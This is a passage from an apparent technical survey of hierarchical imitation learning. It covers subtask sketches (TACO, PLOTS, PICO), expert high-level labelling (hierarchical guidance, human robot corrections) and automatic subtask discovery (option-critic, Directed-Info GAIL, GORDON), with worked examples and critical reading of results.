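| "use toolshed" active | 0 | .054 | .132 | .102 |

For instance, the entry for "use toolshed" at step 3 is $.7\times(.504\times.3+.054\times.7)=.132$. The likelihood is the last entry in that row, .102. The .005 above it is for the alignment that stays in "get wood" throughout, and we exclude it because that alignment doesn't match the sketch.

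With only three alignments, we can check the total directly:

| Switch to "use toolshed" | Probability of the actions | Probability of the switches | Product | Share of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 2 | .9 × .2 × .7 × .9 = .113 | .3 × .7 × .7 = .147 | .017 | 16% |
| Before step 3 | .9 × .8 × .7 × .9 = .454 | .7 × .3 × .7 = .147 | .067 | 65% |
| Before step 4 | .9 × .8 × .2 × .9 = .130 | .7 × .7 × .3 = .147 | .019 | 19% |

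The boundary after the pickup accounts for about 65 per cent of the likelihood. The STOP probabilities are the same everywhere, so it is the most likely boundary only because of the actions.

These shares determine the next update. The move right at step 3 trains "use toolshed" with a weight of .81 and "get wood" with a weight of .19, whereas CTC-BC would assign it entirely to one of them. The update also changes the STOP probabilities. Among the alignments still in "get wood" after step 2, 78 per cent switch before step 3. This is well above the current STOP probability of 30 per cent, so "get wood" becomes more likely to stop there. Only 16 per cent switch before step 2, so STOP becomes less likely at that point. Over many updates, the boundary becomes more certain and each subpolicy gets cleaner data.

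As in training from rewards, a second task helps to determine what a name covers. If every recording were of "make planks", a "get wood" subpolicy that also walked halfway to the toolshed might fit as well as one that stopped after picking up the wood. It would fit recordings of "make sticks" less well, because there the walk after the pickup leads to the workbench. The likelihood as written also has no factor for a STOP after the last subtask, so a subpolicy learns when to stop only from recordings in which another subtask follows its own. If "use toolshed" always came last, its subpolicy would learn never to stop.

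### Why random interference with STOP helps

Joint training can also settle on a bad boundary. Suppose the random starting weights give "get wood" a .9 probability of choosing STOP before step 2, with the rest of the example unchanged. A switch before step 2 now has 80 per cent of the likelihood and the correct switch 15 per cent, even though the actions are four times as likely under the correct one. "Use toolshed" then trains mostly on picking up wood and becomes more likely to do it, which further raises the early switch's share of the likelihood. Eventually one alignment has nearly all the weight, and the subpolicies no longer train on steps they could have fitted well.

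Shiarlis and colleagues counter this with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network each time it runs. They apply it to the part of a subpolicy that computes STOP, so the STOP probabilities change from one pass to the next. In some passes the .9 falls back towards .3, and the correct alignment gets most of the weight again. They reduce the dropout rate as training proceeds so that the boundaries can settle. Dropout greatly improved the results in the larger test worlds. When Lu and colleagues reran TACO, they tried several dropout rates and schedules. The settings made little difference in a robot task, but the crafting game required a search for good values.

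### Four simulated tests

Besides Nav-World, Shiarlis and colleagues used the crafting game (Craft), with sketches of two to four names and recordings of at most 20 steps. In the third environment, Dial, a simulated six-jointed robot arm presses the digits of a PIN on a number pad. A four-digit PIN takes about 200 steps. The fourth environment is a version of Dial that replaces the joint angles and distances to the digits with camera images.

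The table gives the percentage of time steps in held-out recordings that each method assigned to the right subtask. The subpolicies in the last row were cloned from recordings with the true boundaries marked, then used to align the held-out recordings in the same way as TACO's subpolicies.

| Method | Nav-World | Craft | Dial | Dial from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 95.3 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
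| CTC-BC, simple feedforward network (an MLP) | 89.0 | 41.4 | 90.1 | 84.6 |
| CTC-BC, recurrent network | 80.0 | 57.1 | 93.4 | 48.8 |
| Cloning from true boundaries | 94.6 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 98.2 |

The CTC-BC figures in the Dial column are unreliable. The main text lists 90.1 and 93.4 for its two networks, but a second version of the table in the paper's appendix lists 31.4 and 28.6. The lower figures fit the accompanying discussion, which reports that CTC could not align the Dial recordings and that the resulting agents never completed a PIN. TACO's figure is 98.9 in the appendix, nearly the same as in the main text.

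Shiarlis and colleagues attribute CTC's poor alignment in Craft to the states, which are lists of 1,076 zeros and ones. A network that takes states and actions together as input has trouble detecting changes in the pattern of such data. TACO predicts the action from the state, so it can detect a switch between subpolicies when one subpolicy's predictions start to fail.

The agents also had to carry out sketches longer than any in training. In Nav-World, they trained on three destinations and had to visit four. In Dial, they trained on four-digit PINs, with the digits shuffled around the pad in each recording, and then had to enter five digits on the standard layout, which they had never seen. Success fell as the PINs grew longer, since every extra digit is another chance to fail, but it fell more slowly for TACO than for cloning from true boundaries. These tests show that the subpolicies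 can run in new sequences. In one respect, the tests are easier than making a bed in Craft, because colours or digits can come in any order and the demonstrations already mix them freely. In Craft, Shiarlis and colleagues tested TACO on new maps but not on new tasks.

Comparing TACO with cloning from true boundaries shows what an agent would gain if somebody marked every switch. Given enough recordings, TACO came close to this cloning in Nav-World and matched or beat it in Craft. In Dial, TACO did better with 1,000 and 1,200 recordings. Shiarlis and colleagues suggest that training over many possible boundaries prevents overfitting, and they cite the better alignment of TACO's subpolicies on new recordings. The alignment figures support this only weakly. In Craft, TACO scores 95.6 and the clones score 99.4, and in the appendix TACO's lead in Dial shrinks to 0.2 points.

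TACO therefore seems to need more recordings in exchange for fewer marks. Extra recordings took almost no effort in these experiments because programs produced them all, using a controller in Nav-World and Dial and a trained reinforcement-learning agent in Craft. The demonstrations also used DART, a technique that disturbs the demonstrator with random noise so that the recordings include recoveries from small errors. A person would have to give each demonstration in real time, and the tests had no human demonstrators or annotators.

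### Does the sketch improve the alignment?

Mu, Goel and Brunskill (2019) point out in *PLOTS* that Shiarlis and colleagues did not compare TACO with a method that discovers subtasks without a sketch. Lu and colleagues later made such a comparison. The original demonstrations were not public, so Lu and colleagues used a rule-based player in Craft to record 500 each for an axe, shears and a bed, and they recorded another 1,400 in Dial. They also added a version of Craft in which the agent sees only its surroundings.

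Their own method, the Ordered Memory Policy Network (OMPN), is a single cloned policy with several levels of memory. At each step the network estimates, for every level, whether the subtask stored there is complete, and completed lower levels cause a higher one to update. A burst of activity at the higher levels therefore marks a boundary. The user supplies the number of subtasks, and a program places that many boundaries. The figures are again percentages of correctly labelled steps:

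| Method | Sketch supplied | Craft | Craft, limited view | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Yes | 90 | 66 | 98 |
| OMPN | Yes | 97 | 72 | 82 |
| OMPN | No | 93 | 84 | 87 |
| compILE | No | 86 | 54 | 45 |

TACO's result in Dial was replicated on new data, which makes the original claim more credible. With a limited view, however, TACO dropped to 66 per cent, probably because a subpolicy without memory cannot distinguish a search for wood from a search for iron when neither is in sight. This is less encouraging for real robots, whose cameras rarely show everything.

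The sketch improved OMPN's results in one column and worsened them in two. Lu and colleagues suspect the cause is that they supplied the sketch by attaching it to the observation. The joint agent in the earlier crafting experiments also gained little from sketches supplied as an extra input. TACO uses the sketch within its calculation to rule out every alignment with the wrong order. Neither result shows how well OMPN would do with a sketch used that way. Without a sketch, OMPN finds segments but doesn't name them, so somebody would have to name them before a user could request a new PIN. More recent systems keep the ordered list and have a program find the boundaries, as *Cortex* (2026) does for raw robot recordings.

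Another problem with the scores, raised by Lu and colleagues, is that the "true" boundary is partly a convention. compILE tends to cut one step off, which might reflect a different convention more than a mistake. In the crafting game, "get wood" could end with the USE that picks up the wood or with the first step away from it. A sketch doesn't specify which, and TACO places the boundary wherever it makes the recorded actions easiest to predict.

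### A library of skills in place of a sketch

Rivera, Popek and colleagues (2021), in *PICO*, drop the sketch and start from a library of subpolicies, which they call behaviour primitives. A recurrent network gives each primitive a weight at every step, and PICO's predicted action is the weighted average of the actions the primitives propose:

$$\hat a_t=\sum_{\pi}p(\pi\mid s_t)\,\pi(s_t)$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat a_t$ and the demonstrated action. The most heavily weighted primitive at each step serves as the label. PICO can also add a skill that the library lacks. The user inserts a randomly initialized primitive. It takes over the stretches of a recording that the other primitives predict badly and improves by training on them. The user must know in advance how many skills are missing.

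On 100 simulated demonstrations of a mobile robot arm that reached for a block, grasped it and lifted it, PICO labelled 96 per cent of steps correctly and TACO 74 per cent. In Dial, the figures were 65 and 47 per cent. For the arm test, however, Rivera and colleagues had already trained the reach, grasp and lift primitives on recordings with correct labels at every step, then frozen them, so PICO avoided the sketch by using much more detailed supervision. In a separate test, they replaced one of the three primitives with an untrained one. PICO still labelled the steps accurately, but its predicted actions were noticeably worse for lifting than for the other two skills.

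TACO's 47 per cent in Dial is also hard to reconcile with the 98 per cent that Lu and colleagues obtained. If Rivera and colleagues froze TACO's subpolicies too, they removed the joint training on which the method depends. The baseline may also not have been working properly, since one version crashed repeatedly with numerical errors. So the comparison is weak evidence that PICO aligns better.

Many of PICO's errors in Dial came at the start of a key press, when the arm had begun to move but could still have been heading for any of several digits. The next name in a sketch gives the intended digit, which can't be determined from the state at that moment.

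### When nobody recorded the actions

TACO and PICO both require the demonstrator's action at each step, but a video of someone performing CPR or playing the piano shows the results and not the motor commands. Mu and colleagues consider an agent that has one such sequence of observations and a simulator to practise in, and must find actions that reproduce the sequence. They assume a deterministic world, where the same actions always have the same effects, so the agent can learn a fixed list of actions instead of a policy that responds to the state.

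The basic search works forward one observation at a time. The agent repeats the actions it has already found, tries a new one, and compares the result with the next observation in the demonstration. If they match, it keeps the action. If not, it starts again and tries another. When no two situations look or sound alike, the search takes at most $|A|H$ episodes for a sequence of $H$ observations with $|A|$ possible actions. When different situations can look or sound alike, a match may be accidental, and the agent sometimes has to go back and change an earlier action.

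PLOTS (Procedure Learning from Observations using Subtask Structure) speeds up this search by using possible alignments to predict the actions of repeated subtasks. Suppose the sketch is $A, B, A, C, A$ and the agent has found the first five actions, $e, f, g, e, f$. $A$ could stand for $e, f$ and $B$ for $g$, or $A$ could stand for $e$ and $B$ for $f, g$, with the last $f$ already part of $C$. The agent keeps both hypotheses and scores each by the number of remaining actions it predicts. The first scores 2, because $A$ occurs once more and would consist of two actions, and the second scores 1. When the agent can follow either, it follows the first, and it discards a hypothesis when later observations contradict it. TACO instead starts with known actions and uses them to find an alignment.

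Mu and colleagues tested this on two crafting-world tasks, a piano piece by Bach, and a CPR routine. The table shows the average number of episodes before the agent learned the whole sequence.

| Method | Raft to an island | Gem | Piano | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 137 | 44 | 539 | 2,005 |
| PLOTS with a sketch | 92 | 43 | 405 | 319 |
| PLOTS without a sketch | 80 | 43 | 392 | 286 |
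| Search with a sketch and true boundaries | 72 | 43 | 206 | 455 |

Repetition helped a great deal in three of the tasks and not at all in "get gem", which has no repeated subtasks. But the agent did at least as well without a sketch, when it looked for any run of actions that had already occurred more than once and tried it again. Some useful repeats are too small to appear in a sketch, such as several steps down in a row on the way to the forest. In CPR, even an agent with perfect information about its subtasks, including their boundaries, took longer than the one that looked for repeats by itself. On the piano, knowing the true boundaries nearly halved the number of episodes, while knowing only the order of the subtask names helped much less.

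## What can an expert teach by naming only the next subtask?

People write a sketch before the agent starts, and it stays the same whatever the agent does. If "get wood" stops too early and the agent reaches the toolshed without wood, the sketch provides no way to send it back. An expert who gives high-level labels can see this and name "get wood" again.

Le and colleagues built three training methods around these labels and call the approach *hierarchical guidance*. The labels train the meta-controller and also determine which experience the subpolicies learn from, so that neither the expert nor the agent spends effort on irrelevant parts of the task. Zhang and colleagues compare this division of labour to findings that non-human primates mostly imitate the overall organisation of a skill and learn the fine movements on their own.

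### The expert's operations

Le and colleagues distinguish six things that an expert can do for the agent:

| Operation | What the expert does |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical demonstration | Performs the whole task and names each subtask along the way |
| High-level labelling | Names a good next subtask for every state in which the agent chose one |
| Low-level labelling | Names a good primitive action for every step of one attempt at a subtask and, if necessary, says whether the subtask should end there |
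| Subtask inspection | Says whether one attempt at a subtask passed or failed |
| Full inspection | Says whether the whole task passed or failed |
| Full labelling | Names a good primitive action for every step of an episode, without regard to subtasks |

Ordinary DAgger uses full labelling. The experiments count one unit of expert effort for each labelled state and one for each inspection, however long the attempt was, assuming that an inspector only has to look at the final state. It is much easier to see that a robot has reached the elevator than to give the correct movement at every point on the way.

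Inspection also lets the agent act differently from the expert, because Le and colleagues assume that an agent succeeds at the whole task if it chooses the right subtasks and completes each one.

### Cloning on two levels

The simplest method, hierarchical behavioural cloning, uses only demonstrations. Suppose the expert walks through a maze of rooms and names a direction on entering each one. The meta-controller learns from the states in which the expert chose a direction, paired with the directions chosen. Each subpolicy learns from the steps the expert took while following its direction, so the "north" subpolicy learns from the steps taken while going north. If the subpolicies also have to learn when to stop, each step is labelled with whether the subtask ended there.

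These demonstrations have marked subtask boundaries, which TACO is designed not to need. As is usual with cloning, the learned policies at both levels can make errors that lead to states the demonstrations don't cover.

### DAgger with fewer questions

Hierarchically guided DAgger starts with a few rounds of this cloning and then lets the agent act for itself. Each later round has five steps:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, using its own meta-controller and subpolicies.
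2. The expert inspects the result. If the agent succeeded, the expert does nothing more.
3. If the agent failed, the expert gives a high-level label for every state in which it chose a subtask. All these labels go into the meta-controller's training data.
4. The expert then inspects the attempts in order, for as long as the agent's choices match the labels. At the first attempt that failed, the expert labels its steps with the right primitive actions and goes no further.
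5. The meta-controller and the subpolicies train on everything collected so far.

Suppose the agent makes ten choices, spends five steps on each, and walks into lava during the tenth. If all ten choices were right, the expert inspects the episode once, labels the ten choices, inspects the ten attempts, and labels the five steps of the last one, for a total of 26 inspections and labels. Ordinary DAgger would need an action label for each of the 50 steps. If the third choice was wrong, the expert still labels all ten choices but inspects only the first two attempts and labels no actions, for a total of 13. Le and colleagues also prove general bounds on the amount of labelling the expert must do.

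The expert stops when the agent makes a wrong choice, because teaching it to carry out that choice wouldn't help. If the agent should have gone east from the third room but chose south, teaching it to walk south from there would take up the expert's time and improve a skill that the right route doesn't need.

### Trial and error on the lower level

Guided DAgger still requires an expert who can give the right action at every step. The third method, a hybrid of imitation and reinforcement learning, requires only someone who knows the right subtasks. DAgger trains the meta-controller as before, but each subpolicy learns from a pseudo-reward. Le and colleagues suggest this one for subtask $g$ in state $s$:

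$$\tilde r(s;g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ has succeeded}\\ -1 & \text{if } g \text{ has ended without success}\\ -\kappa & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The small penalty $\kappa$ favours short attempts. If $\kappa$ is 0.01, an agent that reaches the next room in five steps earns 0.96 in total, and one that takes nine steps earns 0.92. To compute the pseudo-reward, a program needs a test for success and a *termination predicate*, which tests whether the subtask has ended, successfully or not.

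The subpolicies learn by Q-learning. For each subtask, the agent maintains an estimate $Q_g(s,a)$ of the discounted pseudo-reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one to explore. It also stores past steps in a *replay buffer*, with one buffer per subtask. After every action it draws a batch of stored steps and moves the estimate for each of them towards

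$$\tilde r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_g(s',a')$$

This is the pseudo-reward the agent received, plus the discounted estimate for its best action in the next state $s'$.

At the end of an episode, the expert checks whether the agent completed the whole task. If it did, all its low-level steps go into the replay buffers. If it didn't, the expert labels the agent's choices of subtask, and only the steps up to the first choice that differs from the expert's go into the buffers. The meta-controller still trains on all the labels, so it can learn which subtask to choose after a mistake.

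### What a wrong choice does to the data

In Montezuma's Revenge, an untrained meta-controller may choose "open the door" at the very start, when the agent has no key and no sequence of actions can succeed. Suppose 90 of the first 100 stored attempts at the door were made without the key. When the agent later arrives with the key, about nine in ten of the examples it trains on still come from those attempts. The network might eventually learn to distinguish the two situations, but most of its training would be wasted on the one where it cannot succeed.

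Le and colleagues call this corruption of the replay buffers, and they consider avoiding it the main reason their method beats a hierarchy trained only by reinforcement learning. With the expert's labels as a filter, the "open the door" subpolicy trains mostly when opening the door is the right subtask.

The filter responds only to bad choices of subtask. If the agent correctly chooses "north", accidentally leaves by the eastern door and then makes the right choice from the new room, the hybrid stores both attempts, so the subpolicies can learn from some of their own mistakes. They get much less practice in places that the agent reaches only through bad choices of subtask, because the agent discards that experience unless the episode succeeds. If the trained meta-controller makes a mistake, it may hand control to a subpolicy that has never practised in that part of the maze.

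### Sixteen rooms

The maze has 17 by 17 cells, and the openings, starting position and target change from maze to maze. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The five subtasks are to enter the room to the north, south, east or west, or to go to the target if it is in the current room. Le and colleagues generated 2,000 mazes, trained on half and tested on the other half, so an agent could not succeed by memorising routes.

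Both hierarchical imitation methods outperformed their ordinary counterparts, which learn a single policy without subtasks. Guided DAgger did best, reaching a success rate close to 100 per cent in fewer than 1,000 episodes. It used far fewer low-level labels than ordinary DAgger. The expert gave most of these labels early in training, and once the agent could move reliably between rooms, the expert mainly had to correct its choice of direction.

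To test the hybrid, Le and colleagues compared it with h-DQN, a 2016 method that has the same two levels but uses reinforcement learning for both. The two learners had similar networks, and a program signaled to both when a subtask had ended and whether it had succeeded. The h-DQN agent did not reach the target in any experiment. Even with perfect subpolicies, it would have to find a route of ten to twelve choices with four or five options each, or about one million to 244 million possible sequences.

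Le and colleagues then carried out the first half of the best path for h-DQN, leaving it five or six choices and at most about 16,000 possible sequences. Its success rate rose but levelled off at about 30 per cent. The hybrid, which had to solve the whole maze, still quickly overtook h-DQN.

The comparison shows that high-level labels help a lot when the hard part of a task is deciding where to go. But h-DQN lacks both the labels that teach the meta-controller and the filter on the subpolicies' experience, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. Testing an agent that received the labels but stored all its low-level experience would have separated the two effects.

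### Why the hybrid needs more high-level labels

The hybrid needs no low-level labels, but it uses more high-level labels than either hierarchical cloning or guided DAgger because its lower level learns slowly. The agent has to discover how to get through a door through Q-learning, whereas in guided DAgger the expert supplies the right actions. Until the agent learns this, it keeps failing, and the expert provides more high-level labels after every failed episode, whether or not the meta-controller caused the failure.

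Suppose the meta-controller makes all ten choices correctly and each subpolicy succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The agent then completes the task in only 35 per cent of episodes ($0.9^{10}$). In the other 65 per cent, the expert has to label up to ten choices that were already right. If the subpolicies improve to 99 per cent, the expert has to label only about one episode in ten. This matches the maze results, where the number of labels rose rapidly at first and flattened out as the agent became more successful.

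An expert could avoid much of this repetition by first inspecting the subtasks to see whether a bad choice or poor execution caused the failure. But the hybrid also uses the labels to decide which experience to store, so it would then need another way to tell whether the choices were right. Le and colleagues recommend the hybrid when low-level labels are unavailable or harder to obtain than high-level ones.

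### One room of Montezuma's Revenge

The maze requires many choices with short subtasks, whereas the first room of Montezuma's Revenge requires only four choices with much longer subtasks. Most of the difficulty in that room is therefore at the lower level, where the expert gives no direct help. The agent receives a pseudo-reward of 1 for completing a subtask and −1 for losing a life. Le and colleagues also end the episode at the first lost life, because an agent with spare lives could take a shortcut by dying after it has the key.

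They ran the hybrid 100 times, with a limit of 4 million frames of play for all four subpolicies together:

| Subpolicies learned within the limit | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The first two (stair, key) | 89 |
| The first three (and back to the stair) | 81 |
| All four (and the door) | Slightly more than half |

The last subtask takes the longest sequence of actions, and about a third of the runs that learned the first three subtasks failed to learn it in time. Le and colleagues point out that a designer could shorten it by adding an intermediate subtask. The expert cannot help the agent learn the actions within a subtask, but could label the choice of the new one.

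h-DQN was tested on only the first two subtasks, and even then it did not master getting the key in any run. The hybrid's meta-controller performed consistently across runs, while the performance of its subpolicies varied widely. This is what one would expect if the agent had learned to choose subtasks from the labels but had to learn to execute them on its own.

Two adjustments also helped the hybrid. A subpolicy's buffer stays empty until the agent first earns a positive pseudo-reward, so training starts with at least one success. Once a subpolicy succeeds in more than 90 of its last 100 attempts, its training stops, because further Q-learning could make it worse. Le and colleagues also gave h-DQN the delayed start, because without it the agent earned no reward.

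In six of the 100 runs, the hybrid used more than 20,000 high-level labels. A program supplied them, and the maze labels also came from a program, which computed the best route from every cell. Zhang and colleagues write in their 2021 survey that human trainers provided the feedback in this work, but the experiments used none. The experiments show how many labels an agent needs from an expert that makes no mistakes and doesn't tire, but not how long a person would take to provide them or how many would be wrong.

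### Five people with a mouse

In *Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, a course project by Niu and Gu (2020), five people acted as the expert. They guided a simulated four-legged robot through a maze by placing its next destination with a mouse. Niu and Gu used DAgger to train the meta-controller on these choices. They had already trained the low-level policy with reinforcement learning, so the participants didn't have to wait for the robot to learn to walk.

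The destinations were positions rather than names from a fixed list, so a person could ask for almost anything, including things the robot could not do. Niu and Gu told participants to place the destination towards the target but not too far from the robot, and let them practise for 30 episodes first. A good high-level label here depends on what the low-level policy can do as well as on the layout of the maze.

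Each participant trained three versions of the agent for 100 episodes each. The most successful version exceeded a 60 per cent success rate by discarding some of the participants' labels. If an episode failed, it removed each label given $t_d$ steps before the end with probability $e^{-t_d}$. It therefore always removed a label given at the last step, and removed one given a step earlier 37 per cent of the time and one given two steps earlier 14 per cent of the time. Niu and Gu thus use the agent's failures to filter the labels, whereas Le and colleagues treat the expert's labels as correct and use them to filter the agent's experience. Participants also rated this version as requiring less effort than ordinary DAgger. The study had only five participants, aged 23 to 25, so the results are suggestive at best, but they show that a person can train a meta-controller in about 100 episodes when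 the low-level skills already exist.

### Comparing subtasks instead of naming them

An expert may recognise the better of two subtasks without being sure what the best one would be. Le and colleagues proposed such preferences as a possible extension, and Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *MENTOR*, developed a method that uses them. An annotator sees two situations from the agent's recent experience, each with the subgoal that the agent chose, and says which choice was better for reaching the final goal. As in Niu and Gu's maze, a subgoal is a place to reach. A reward model $r$ then learns to predict the answers:

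$$P(\text{first choice preferred})=\frac{e^{r(s_1,g_1)}}{e^{r(s_1,g_1)}+e^{r(s_2,g_2)}}$$

If the model gives the two choices rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, the predicted probability is 62 per cent. The meta-controller uses reinforcement learning with $r$ as its reward, so it has to search for good subgoals, while in hierarchical guidance it can copy them from the labels.

Zhou and colleagues expect people to prefer subgoals close to the final goal, even if the agent can't reach them yet. They therefore penalise the meta-controller for choosing a subgoal beyond a certain distance. The limit increases when the low-level policy succeeds often enough and decreases when it fails too often. This automates what Niu and Gu's participants had to do by judgement.

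On six simulated tasks, MENTOR learned faster than the other methods Zhou and colleagues tested, including an earlier hierarchical method that also used human preferences. But scripts supplied most of the preferences, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well people would make these comparisons.

### Spoken corrections to a real robot

Learning subtasks by trial and error is much less attractive on a physical robot than in simulation, because the robot can break things and collects experience far more slowly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robots often need low-level demonstrations even when people provide the high-level goals. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) accept this and use human labels to improve the upper level afterwards.

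People first operated a two-armed robot by remote control, saying aloud what they were about to do before each skill. Their narration gave every segment of the recordings a label and a boundary. A low-level policy learned to carry out the spoken instructions by behavior cloning, and a high-level policy learned to choose them. A person then watched the robot work and could interrupt it with an instruction such as "move to the left". The robot followed the instruction immediately, and the instruction became a new training example for the high-level policy. The low-level policy stayed fixed after its initial training.

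Shi and colleagues describe this as DAgger at the level of instructions. Unlike the expert in guided DAgger, the person labels only the moments when they choose to intervene. The operators had no background in computer science or robotics, so this is better evidence that ordinary users can supply high-level labels than any of the simulations are.

The first two columns of numbers show the percentage of 20 trials in which the robot completed the last stage of each task, before any corrections. The other two show the gains over the two-level policy, in percentage points, across all stages of the task.

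| Task | Single cloned policy | Two-level policy | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining, no person present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack three items in a bag | 0 | 0 | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Put three ingredients in a bag | 5 | 20 | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Clean sweets off a plate | 55 | 60 | 15–25 | 15–25 |

With 20 trials, a five-point difference is a single trial, so the two-level policy's advantage on the plate before corrections means little. The gains from corrections are larger and appear in all three tasks. In another test, Shi and colleagues replaced the high-level policy with a fixed list of instructions, in the best order they had observed. Success was up to 30 points lower than with the two-level policy before corrections, because the list could not change when something went wrong. This is direct evidence that a high-level label has an advantage over a sketch, at least when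 the low-level skills are unreliable.

Many of the corrections were also much finer than the subtasks in the maze or in Montezuma's Revenge. After retraining, the high-level policy would output instructions to open the gripper wider before trying to grasp an object again, or to wiggle an object that had caught on the bag. When a subtask fails, the expert here can break it into smaller ones, provided that the low-level policy has learned them, whereas in the hybrid of Le and colleagues the expert can only repeat the subtask's name. The recordings for the bag task contained about 1,200 different instructions, and someone had to demonstrate the corresponding movements.

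*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) takes this further by training a low-level policy on several kinds of commands, down to single movements. A human operator or another model can issue these commands. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), a model chooses the subtask at every step, and the low-level policy still decides how to carry it out.

A person who corrects the robot throughout a task is close to a perfect meta-controller, so different instructions could not have prevented most of the remaining failures. Shi and colleagues found that performance under live correction was still far from perfect and not much better than the retrained policy's performance without live correction. They conclude that further progress requires better low-level skills.

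## Can the agent find the subtasks itself, and what if the human's list is poor?

Sketches and high-level labels both start from a list of subtasks that a person chose. An agent that found its own subtasks would save people this work and would not inherit their mistakes. Option-critic, which learns its own subtasks, completed about half as many tasks in the crafting game as the agent with sketches. Newer methods segment behaviour better, but they usually still depend on human help in some less obvious way.

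### How discovered subtasks collapse

Option-critic learns its options, and when to end them, from reward alone. Klissarov and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. Either every option shrinks to a single step, or one option runs for the whole episode. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that both turn the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning, because a one-step option is just a primitive action and an option that never ends is just a policy.

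The reward doesn't prevent this, because primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP. The usual remedy is a *deliberation cost*, a fixed penalty for switching options. A penalty of 0.1 discourages the agent from switching to an option expected to yield only 0.05 more reward, but not to one expected to yield 0.2 more. Someone has to set the penalty, and Klissarov and colleagues consider a more general solution an open problem.

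Learning from demonstrations has similar problems. *DDCO* (Krishnan, Fox and colleagues, 2017) reports that the meta-controller sometimes ignored the options and used only primitive actions. In other runs, one option took over most of the states, or several options learned the same subtask. Starting from better weights and training the network in stages greatly reduced these failures.

### Codes instead of names

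*Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy gets reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The policy acts in the environment during training, so it also learns from states that its own mistakes lead to.

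The method adds a code $c_t$, which takes one of a fixed number of values at each step and serves as a subtask label with no predefined meaning. In the first of two training stages, an encoder selects the code from the current state and the previous code, and a decoder predicts the expert's action from the state and the code. The code is most useful where the expert acts differently in similar states, so it tends to take different values in those parts of the demonstration.

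In the second stage, the encoder $q$ stays fixed while the policy trains against the discriminator, with an extra reward for

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(c_t\mid c_{1:t-1},\tau_{1:t})\big]$$

where $\tau_{1:t}$ is the agent's behaviour up to step $t$. This keeps the policy from ignoring the code. If the encoder gives the active code a probability of .9, the step contributes −0.11, and if it gives it only .2, the step contributes −1.61. Earlier methods inferred a single code from the whole trajectory, but an agent halfway through a task doesn't know the rest of it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) does let its encoder read the whole sequence during training. A learned gate then decides at each step whether to keep the current controller or switch to a new one, again without subgoal labels.

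A segmentation can be correct and still not be what a person had in mind. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the expert draws a circle clockwise and then retraces it anticlockwise, so the same position requires opposite directions on the two passes. With two codes available, the encoder divided the drawing into semicircles. Sharma and colleagues call this a valid solution, but they wanted one code for each direction, and they got it by adding a penalty for every change of code. The penalty is a small amount of human supervision, because it favours longer subtasks without naming them.

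An agent may also find good segments without being able to carry them out. On two simulated walking robots, the method got about as much reward as plain GAIL. In a pick-and-place task with 500 demonstrations, it separated picking from placing correctly, but the robot would reach the object and fail to grasp it. The robot succeeded much more often once Sharma and colleagues added ordinary cloning, which trained it to match the expert's action on the demonstrated states.

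### Segments from images alone

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) does without the expert's actions as well. Its method gives every frame one of $K$ labels, grouping frames that look alike and penalising different labels on frames close together in time. It then finds recurring pairs of labels and merges each pair into a larger unit, such as "collect wood, make workbench". The user supplies $K$, the maximum number of skills.

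The main score is the number of steps that a discovered segment and a true one share, divided by the number that either covers. On a five-skill task in a two-dimensional game, the new method scored 66 per cent, compared with 45 for compILE and 30 for OMPN, although both of those had the true order of the subtasks. On an easier task with two skills, compILE and OMPN each scored about 75 and the new method 63. Knowing the order is evidently not enough to find the boundaries, but the comparison did not include TACO, which uses the order to rule out alignments.

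The full version of Minecraft was much harder. With 14 skill categories, the score was 38 per cent, partly because walking towards wood looks the same as walking towards stone. An agent using the discovered hierarchy learned to collect a log in half of its attempts, while agents with the true structure always succeeded. The true structure came from a program that tracked the inventory, so a human list, written as code, was still clearly better in this game.

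### GORDON finds boundaries in a learned reward

Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, find boundaries by measuring progress towards the goal. They recorded 25 videos of each three-dimensional task, with a person operating a simulated robot, and kept no record of the actions. Their method then works as follows:

1. It turns each frame into a graph of the objects, their positions and the distances between them. It leaves out the robot and gives double weight to objects that have moved.
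2. A network learns to represent each graph as a point $z_t$, so that similar stages of different recordings lie close together.
3. The reward for a frame is the negative distance to the average final point, $-\lVert z_t-z_g\rVert$, plus a bonus when a classifier judges that the goal has been reached.
4. In long tasks this reward rises in steps, for example when a shoe goes into a box. Sharp changes in its slope become the boundaries, and their number determines the number of subtasks.
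5. Each segment gets its own reward and its own subpolicy, and a program runs the subpolicies in order.

The table compares full-task success with that of an agent whose subtasks and rewards people had written by hand.

| Task | Stages | GORDON | Hand-written subtasks and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 2 | 95.0% | 62.5% |
| Put shoes in a box | 3 | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| Take shoes out of a box | 3 | 56.2% | 41.2% |
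| Empty a container | 3 | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| Average | | 74.4% | 49.0% |

An agent with one hand-written reward for the whole task never completed any of the four tasks, so dividing the task mattered. GORDON's 25-point lead over the hand-written subtasks is harder to interpret. In plots for three tasks, its boundaries fall close to the simulator's stage endings, which suggests that the lead comes from better rewards within the stages rather than from better boundaries. The success rate of the hand-written version also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 40 points over five training runs in three of the four tasks.

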